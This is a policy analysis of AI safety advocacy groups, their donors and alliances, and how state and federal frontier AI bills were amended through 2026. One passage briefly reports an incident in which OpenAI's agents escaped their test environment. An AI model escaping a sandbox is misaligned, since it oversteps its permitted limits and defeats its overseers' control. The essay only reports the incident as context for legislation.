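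The method that worked for Waymo's cars won't settle arguments about catastrophe either, because by Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that the yearly risk was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. Legislators will have to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement, as the railroad agency did. Therapists and drivers have little to contribute to that.

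## Safety advocates and their political allies

Therapists and railway workers fought over AI through existing organisations. People who feared an AI catastrophe had to build their own, even though anyone who stood to be safer could leave the work to others. Some of these new groups are now rich. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the Public First network, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days.

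### Who paid to organise the cause

Much of the early money came from a few wealthy people. Jack Walker had found similar patrons behind most citizen groups. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna financed Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Two years later FLI published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

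Many of the cause's early donors and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its members often prioritize dangers that could kill everyone, so Olson's exception for people who expect a nearly infinite benefit fits them fairly well.

AI researchers gave safety advocates credibility. In May 2023 hundreds of them, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. People who work on AI have also given money. Gage lists Anthropic researchers among the donors to Public First's committees, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street as backers of an allied committee, Dream NYC.

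Anthropic itself had supplied about a quarter of Public First Action's money by the end of June. Its July gift would have raised that share to about 40% if nobody else gave that month. The group doesn't name most of its other donors, so outsiders can't work out their shares. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* contrasts this with the super PAC Leading the Future, which discloses its donors.

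Parents became involved because of harm they say chatbots did to their children. Matthew and Maria Raine told Congress in September 2025 that a chatbot had encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to kill himself and had offered to write his suicide note. They are suing OpenAI. Unlike the future victims of a catastrophe, a family that has lost a child knows what the harm was and whom it blames. A few such families can influence legislators without money or a large membership.

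### What the different groups want

| Strand | Examples | How it organised | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Public First Action, FLI, Center for AI Safety, PauseAI | Wealthy donors, AI company staff | Safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection; some want a ban on superintelligence |
| Present harms | AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League | Foundations, universities, civil rights groups | Tests for discrimination, limits on surveillance |
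| Child safety | Parents RISE!, Common Sense Media | Affected families, older campaigns about social media | Age limits, safer chatbots, the right to sue |
| Conservative | Humans First, Alliance for a Better Future | Family-policy groups, Trump supporters | State powers, parental control, limits on technology companies |

Public First Action's demands are fairly moderate. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that the group sent candidates a questionnaire about transparency, children, jobs, national security and whistleblowers. Although it worries mainly about catastrophe, it campaigns partly on children's safety, which is easier to explain to voters. Its first advertisement, in Tennessee, praised a children's online safety bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. It later announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails,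 including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

FLI wants much more than Public First does. A lab could meet every demand in Public First's questionnaire and still be developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. PauseAI, a protest group, wants an international halt.

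Campaigners against present harms have money too, though they don't spend it on candidates. A group of foundations has committed $500 million to Humanity AI, a fund that pays for technologists, researchers and advocates. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, which is one of the funders, said the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies".

### The quarrel between "doomers" and "ethicists"

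In 2024 the catastrophic-risk and present-harm campaigners spent much of their energy arguing with each other. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, called them "doomers" and "ethicists". The ethicists thought that talk of extinction was hype, or a trick to distract from the harm AI was already doing. Many doomers thought the present harms were trivial next to a catastrophe. Politics made the quarrel worse, because the ethicists shared the left's concerns about labour, race and the environment, while many doomers were closer to libertarians or national security hawks.

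Arnold and Toner, both at the Georgetown centre, argued that the two camps could support several of the same policies:

- **Expertise in government**, so that officials don't depend on companies to explain the technology.
- **Better measurement** of what AI systems can do and how they fail.
- **Third-party audits**, with a public body overseeing the auditors, as in financial accounting.
- **Disclosure**, including a public system for tracking incidents.
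- **Clear liability**, so that developers of unreasonably dangerous AI pay for the damage.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, from the same period, added that technology companies were exploiting the split. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged politicians to focus on current problems instead of speculative ones. The essay also cited a finding that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations.

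A few groups had already worked on both the existing harms of algorithms and the catastrophic risks of AI. Encode began in 2020, when Sneha Revanur, then 15, campaigned against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that assess a defendant's risk. Four years later, Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes.

Legislators have since adopted part of the common agenda, but mainly to address one camp's concern, which is catastrophes. The state frontier laws require disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Neither a hiring program that rejected ten thousand qualified black applicants nor a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would count as a catastrophe under these laws. The camps can therefore both support audits but disagree about what auditors should look for.

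### The alliance against preemption

A much broader alliance formed in 2025, when Congress considered the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its members didn't have to agree on which AI rules were best, because they all wanted to keep the states' power to make them. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes their reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared that the moratorium would undo a law protecting children. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing state powers. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large populist audience, didn't want "tech bros" to go unregulated for a decade. Unions and left-wing Democrats also opposed the moratorium.

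Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the proposed ban on state AI laws to five years and exempted some of those laws. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office. Conservative opposition was probably decisive, because Republicans had enough votes to pass the bill without Democrats.

Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, recalls in *Fighting for a Better Future* that a sizable share of the small circle working on conservative AI policy had coordinated against the moratorium in a Signal group chat. In September 2025 they met to plan for the next attempt and agreed on the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state laws only if it passed strong protections of its own.

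In March 2026 FLI announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of shared principles. Its endorsers include PauseAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders and several parents' groups. According to The Verge, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it after months of conversations with FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark. Her union had accepted money from OpenAI and Anthropic the year before. FLI's Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations.

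The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the safety movement's political allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Some evangelicals object that humans, made in God's image, should not build something to supersede them. Joe Allen, a writer who works with Bannon, calls the attempt one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". A lab could address a worry about bioweapons with better tests, but tests would not satisfy Allen because he objects to the attempt itself.

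They also disagree about preemption. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said in comments posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that preemption is "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passes a comprehensive law. Such a law could split the alliance. If Congress offered strict duties on frontier labs in return for ending state chatbot laws, catastrophic-risk groups might accept even though parents' groups would lose the laws they had won.

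### Two conservative groups under suspicion

People on both left and right doubt that Humans First is what it appears to be. Its March 2026 meeting in a New York church drew engineers worried about creativity and neighbours worried about electricity bills. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI, called the group "a censorship power play" the same evening, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Amy Kremer, a long-time Trump supporter, was its director of conservative coalitions at the time and later became its chair.

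The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the possibility that Kremer was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had started. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* reported that Humans First was relying on a left-wing network to stage protests against data centres in more than a dozen cities. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes some progressives who wanted to join a protest against the data-centre company CoreWeave but were uneasy about Kremer's politics. If these reports are right, outsiders helped conservatives to organise, but that doesn't make the conservatives insincere. Allen, for example, had published a book against such technology well before Humans First appeared.

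Sources disagree about the aims of Alliance for a Better Future (ABF). In March 2026, Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* presented it as a coalition for stricter regulation, but Gage calls it "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future. Both almost certainly mean the same organisation, and Axios describes its policy aims more accurately.

The Alliance for Better Future (ABF) policy council, which Littlejohn chairs, includes the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. In ABF's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), chief executive Janet Kelly accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and an end to state protections. ABF lobbies on children's online safety, privacy and intellectual property, according to *Alliance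 for a Better Future*, congress.wiki's summary of lobbying filings.

The "pro-AI" label seems to come from ABF's election spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, attributes about $2 million in spending to ABF, all in support of Republican Senate candidates. ABF's advertisement for Roger Marshall in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Although that sounds like an industry advertisement, a conservative group can want rules for AI and still not want Sanders to write them, and backing Republicans doesn't make ABF an ally of Leading the Future.

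The Kansas race shows how party loyalty divides people who want tougher rules. ABF supported Marshall, but Tomorrow Together, a Democratic committee that also favours regulation, attacked him as part of a $2.5 million campaign against two Republican senators (Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). There is a small chance that a second group shares ABF's name, which the committee's filings with the Federal Election Commission would rule out.

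### Are safety advocates an interest group too?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If he is right, safety groups are supplying the moral case for rules that would profit Anthropic, as Yandle's theory would suggest. Advocates could also have their own interests, since alarm about AI brings them donations, jobs and influence.

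Plenty of money connects safety advocates and Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and Jaan Tallinn, another co-founder of FLI, led its first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of it will probably go to AI safety. Even a donor who gives away all the profit will have more to give if Anthropic's shares rise. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders among the AI companies and investors that spend money to buy political influence. White, quoted by WYSU (2026), thinks the fight between the super PACs mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

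People also move between these institutions. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the common-ground essay, once worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a safety research group and in 2024 became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Open Philanthropy also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. These careers could spread a shared view of the problem even if no one did a lab any favours. They also have an innocent explanation, since few people understand frontier models and most who do learned at a lab or a safety group.

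Audits would create paid work for some of the same people. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's political arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a bill that would have required audits. Critics pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, and he responded by giving up his shares. The conflict of interest was real, but audits would probably bring in too little money to explain the whole movement. If ten labs each paid $2 million a year for audits, the market would be worth $20 million a year, an amount Public First Action raised in ten days. Continuous federal assessments could be worth much more.

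Many advocates have opposed the labs, including Anthropic. FLI's 2025 safety index gave Anthropic the best overall grade of any company, but only a C+, and a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that it stop racing towards more powerful AI. SB 1047's sponsors wanted a stronger bill than Anthropic would support. Encode filed a brief against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits that had criticized it for information about their funding.

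Anthropic would gain nothing from FLI's proposed ban, which would prohibit the company's main project. The charge is more plausible for Public First, which gets much of its money from Anthropic and takes a similar position on preemption. There is no well-known case of Public First fighting Anthropic over a bill. Yet others can evidently reach this position without being paid to, since Littlejohn's group had settled on the same bargain, giving up state laws in exchange for strong federal ones, months before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action.

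Money from a lab can affect which issues a group stays silent on, even if it doesn't change what the group says. Anthropic's plan sets a looser deadline for incident reports than New York or Illinois does. If Congress adopted that deadline and Public First stayed silent while other safety groups objected, its silence would be evidence that it depends on Anthropic. A full list of Public First's donors would also help show whether it does.

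Other labs have also found allies among advocates. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed rival California ballot measures on chatbots, then in January 2026 united behind a single measure. The clauses each side gave up matter most, as they did with Philip Morris and the anti-smoking campaign.

### Can public-interest groups prevent capture?

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that advocacy groups can protect a regulator from capture. A regulator and a company deal with each other for years, and both save money if the company obeys voluntarily and the regulator forgives honest mistakes. But this cooperation also makes it easy for the regulator to forgive serious violations. They proposed giving a public-interest group the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with the company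 and the same power to go to court as the regulator has. If the regulator let a serious violation pass, the group could take up the case itself.

If a lab has a one-in-five chance of winning over the regulator and an independent one-in-five chance of winning over the group, its chance of winning over both is one in 25. Having both offers less protection if the two chances are connected, for instance because the lab's shareholders fund the group and its former staff run the agency.

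The group could also abuse its position by rejecting sensible compromises or trading its approval for money. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could campaign to replace one that had become too soft or too extreme. The AI safety movement's divisions help here, because a lab that befriended Public First would still face PauseAI, the teachers' union and parents who are suing chatbot companies, and these critics don't depend on the same donors.

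American frontier AI laws give advocacy groups only part of what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Advocates can read the safety plans that labs must publish, but they are not guaranteed a place in talks between labs and officials. They also cannot sue if a lab breaks its plan and the attorney general does nothing.

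## How state and federal frontier AI bills were written and changed

Advocacy groups and labs both had more say over frontier AI laws while legislators were still writing them. Successive versions of a bill show what each side won and lost, but not always why. A clause may disappear because a company objected, a governor threatened a veto, or the bill's author changed their mind. The best evidence of influence is a legislator's admission that they accepted a group's amendment. If we know only that a group wanted a change that was later made, it could be a coincidence.

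### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. California lets outside groups formally sponsor a legislator's bill, and three sponsored this one: Encode, Economic Security California Action (which campaigns on economic inequality) and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

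California's SB 1047 is one of the few documented cases of a lab changing an AI safety bill. An earlier version would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the labs, and would have let the attorney general seek penalties before a model had caused harm. In July 2024, Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to remove both provisions. In August, legislators dropped the agency, limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Wiener said he had accepted several but not all of Anthropic's proposals.

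It is harder to decide whether this was regulatory capture. Anthropic argued that officials did not yet know which safety practices worked, so the state should let labs experiment and hold them responsible for the results. But penalties imposed after a catastrophe do little for its victims, and the lab responsible might be unable to pay.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill after the amendments. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

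Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI*, published by CCIA, a technology trade group that opposes such laws, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto letter, Newsom also complained that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold, so this complaint probably wasn't decisive. The two bills differed much more in what they required of labs.

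### SB 53 and the governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on AI rules. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. The group's June 2025 report still favoured outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more transparency.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a proposal to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster for researchers. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored his previous bill, sponsored this one too, together with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. In July Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and credited the report by the governor's expert advisers, who therefore influenced the law more visibly than any lab did.

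The July version also required yearly outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits in September, shortly before the final vote, and reserved the heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Technology trade groups opposed the bill and may have had the audits removed, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Wiener also had his own reason to drop the audits, because Newsom had vetoed a bill that contained them the year before.

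Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. In an August letter, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat labs as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law grants only a small part of this request. If a suitable federal incident-reporting rule exists, California may let labs follow it instead of the state's own rule. The letter shows that OpenAI wanted a provision like this, but not that OpenAI was responsible for it.

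### New York's RAISE Act after passage

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have stopped labs from releasing models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment noted in July. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

CCIA overstated the act's reach when it objected that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models. A developer was responsible for harm that someone else inflicted only if its own conduct was a substantial factor and it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm.

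The removal of the act's audit clause is harder to trace. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says New York had "initially passed" an audit requirement, which negotiators later removed. But the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the passed bill mentions no audits and lists them as something a Michigan bill would add. If the summary is complete, the clause was removed before the legislature voted, probably in the legislature's negotiations in the spring of 2025 rather than the governor's talks that autumn.

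Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would then pass agreed revisions, called chapter amendments. These brought the act closer to California's SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). They removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office to oversee labs, which California does not have.

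Hochul said the law would give the leading technology states a common benchmark. That aim would explain the changes without lobbying, but a governor under pressure from companies could have given the same reason. The NYU centre mentions heavy industry influence but doesn't name a company that asked for a particular change. In the weeks before the signing, Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target and Trump issued his order against state AI laws. Either event could have made Hochul more cautious, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

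### How Illinois kept its audits

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by a large majority in late May 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says a key voice in the debate (apparently OpenAI) had a "sudden change of heart" and backed the bill. Anthropic also endorsed it.

The opponents were trade groups, including NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. This objection had some merit, but the law gives everyone until 2028 to prepare, and there is little reason to train auditors until someone has to hire them. Google and Meta belong to both NetChoice and CCIA, so a lab may help fund the campaign against a bill without taking a public position on it.

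Illinois probably found it easier to keep the audits that advocates wanted because the audits are modest. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains, the auditor checks whether a lab follows the safety plan it wrote for itself, not whether the plan is any good. A lab can fail an audit if it promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and doesn't, but it can hardly fail for saying it "may" ask outside experts for advice, since that commits it to nothing.

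Illinois also reserved AI regulation for the state, so its cities cannot add their own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Supporters of federal preemption want Congress to restrict the states in much the same way.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as revised | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
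| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | Accounts differ | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The state bills became weaker in the same way. Both bans on dangerous releases disappeared and the fines shrank, while the duties to publish plans and report incidents survived. The texts show little sign of union influence. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three enacted laws look intentionally coordinated. That is possible, especially since groups such as Encode work in several states, but legislators also copy each other without coordinating, and a bill that one governor has already signed is an obvious one to copy.

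### The failed freeze on state laws

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, included in a budget bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most legislation needs, but every provision has to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

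Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the proposal, as had the unions, parents' groups, Republican governors and populist conservatives who defended state powers. After Cruz's compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

That vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause he had written, because it was already going to fail and supporting it would only have annoyed voters. Many of the 99 senators probably would have accepted some form of preemption. The main evidence that advocates influenced the result is the conservatives' appeals to Blackburn in the days before the vote.

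Congressional leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill later in 2025 and failed again. Trump issued his executive order on 11 December. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but notes that it did not stop the frontier laws. States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, so companies that wanted a single national rule had reason to keep asking Congress for one.

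### From a wide ceiling to a narrow one

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin joined them. The draft would impose federal duties in exchange for preempting state law.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws. Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have displaced laws that have little to do with catastrophes, including a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarking. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, but their states could not have set stricter ones for model development.

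The draft drew immediate opposition. Brad Carson, who leads both Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Public First, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". ARI had already begun advertising against the idea in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's focus on catastrophes and loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify its preemption clause. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat also undercut the plan, and describes a party split between members who wanted a compromise and members who wanted sweeping rules.

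The sponsors published a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, containing only the parts of the June draft that concern the Commerce Department. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says that seven weeks of feedback led the sponsors to narrow the preemption clause and sharpen the rules on audits and reporting. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, praised them for taking the feedback seriously. The sponsors and the advocates therefore agree that criticism changed the bill, which is better evidence than the timing alone.

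The wording confirms that the clause became narrower. States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. They could still protect minors, regulate how companies use AI, set their own terms for buying AI and enforce general laws. California's training-data law would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

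But the sponsors also dropped the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, so states would get back more of their power but permanently lose the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this and warned that loose drafting could endanger state laws that protect patients and consumers. That warning has some basis, because the bill's clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not clearly limited to catastrophes. A developer might use it to challenge a state law requiring reports of dangerous medical advice.

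The FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's requirement for 60 days' notice of AI-related layoffs and its whistleblower protection. A bill limited to the Commerce Department's work would naturally leave out labour law, so these omissions don't show that companies defeated the unions. State whistleblower protections may also survive, since they are not among the three areas closed to the states.

### Who could make a lab fix a problem

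Under the FRONTIER Act, a large lab would hire its own auditor every year to check whether it had followed its safety plan. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the lab or a fee that depended on the result. The very largest labs would also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and the lab's other safeguards were adequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' text defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could meet the standard, because its expected damage would be $10 billion. ARI would like Congress to debate whether labs, which profit from releasing models, should make this calculation themselves.

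The verifier would report to the lab and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The lab would have 14 days to describe how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the response was good enough. A lab that skipped these steps would face a fine. The bill sets no fine for a lab that completes them but openly plans to do too little, though later regulations could make some corrections mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model.

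This emergency power is closer to Anthropic's June plan than to OpenAI's, which gave officials no power to stop a release. Anthropic published its plan six weeks before the bill appeared, but there is no direct evidence that the sponsors took the power from it. Another possible influence was an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Houchin cited the incident, dating it to the week the bill was introduced. It may have won the bill some support, but it's unlikely to explain a section of about 16 pages with its own hearings, deadlines and appeals.

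The idea of licensed verifiers has a clearer origin. Fathom, a nonprofit, promoted "independent verification organisations" before the bill adopted the term, and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, welcomed the result. A shared term is stronger evidence of influence than a shared goal, although anyone could have copied the term from Fathom's published work.

Trahan's office collected praise for the bill from nine organisations, including Encode, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". None of the nine was a lab, a union or a state government. The sponsors may not have wanted to advertise support from labs, so the list is weak evidence of what labs thought of the bill.

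| Federal proposal | State laws | Who chooses the auditor | Power over a lab | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Ceiling for ten years, later five | No audits | None | States could lose broadband money |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Ceiling on laws about developing models, for three years | Federal officials license the auditors | Lawsuits, including by state attorneys general | Up to $1 million a day |
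| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Narrow ceiling with no end date | The lab, which must pick a licensed verifier if it is very large | Court orders; emergency suspension of a model | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million and possible prison for defying an emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Floor | An outside body checks labs; how it is chosen is not announced | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Civil penalties |

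### The Senate talks and the November proposals

House committees had taken no action on the FRONTIER Act by September, when attention moved to the Senate draft, which would preempt state laws and create a power to block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the draft the most likely route to action that year but expected its progress to be difficult because negotiators disagreed about how far to go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, voiced her concerns publicly during the talks.

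In October Cantwell released her own principles, which would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). OpenAI's plan includes a similar role. But advocates had asked for better government testing long before OpenAI did, so the similarity is weak evidence that the company influenced Cantwell.

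On 19 November, the day Trahan released another revision of the FRONTIER proposal, three other House members published an outline of a rival bill. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would require safety plans and incident reports and let officials stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger.

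The proposal differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in that it would let states go further. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to adopt their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The 26 attorneys general had asked Congress for this in September, two months before the outline appeared. Neither sponsor mentioned their letter, so the only evidence of a link is the timing and the similar content.

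### Why coalitions break over preemption

Legislators can compromise on most clauses in a safety bill. If one side wants audits every six months and the other wants none, they can settle on one a year. Preemption is harder to compromise on because it determines who may write the next rule. A group that loses an argument over audits in Congress can try again in Illinois if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling that stops states from requiring more.

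The groups that defeated the moratorium also have different things to lose. A state attorney general loses power under any ceiling, however strict the federal duties are. A group that worries about catastrophes may gain, because a federal law could include an emergency power that no state has. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for laws that protect minors gives parents' groups, but not attorneys general, less reason to object, whether or not the sponsors intended this.

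Carson accepts preemption in principle but campaigned against the June draft because it gave too little in return. Advocates who accept it in principle can still disagree about whether a particular bill is strong enough. ARI asked for critical changes to the FRONTIER Act, while the Alliance for a Better Future called it a serious step forward.

A federal floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, would lose a different set of supporters. Labs would gain little by endorsing it because they would have to obey both the federal law and every stricter state law. Republicans who want a single national market would object for a similar reason. Maloy's support shows that some Republicans care more about state powers, but one sponsor is not evidence of a majority.

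A federal ceiling on state AI rules is harder to accept for people who distrust federal enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue under the federal law, but a state's case would stop if the US attorney general then sued over the same violation. A US attorney general friendly to a lab could therefore end a state's case by bringing a weak one and settling it. States that had kept their own laws could still sue under them.

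Another problem is that state duties would end before federal ones began. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027, states would lose their power over frontier safety that day, but labs would have until 1 March 2028 to publish federal safety plans. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers. If it used all of that time, the largest labs would not need a verifier until late August 2028 at the earliest. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never start.

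AVERI suggested ending state duties only when their federal replacements are ready. This would remove the gap between them and still give labs the national rule they want. A lab that rejected the change would find it hard to argue that it only wanted to avoid conflicting rules.

### What Democratic control changes in 2027

Democrats will be able to block preemption more reliably than they can pass a safety law. From January 2027 they will choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote in either chamber. Cantwell is next in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans will also lose control of the budget process they used for the moratorium in 2025.

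Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will be well short of that. Trump could also veto a bill that sets a floor, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. A law is therefore still most likely to pass through a bargain with Republicans, or as a clause in a bill that Trump badly wants to sign.

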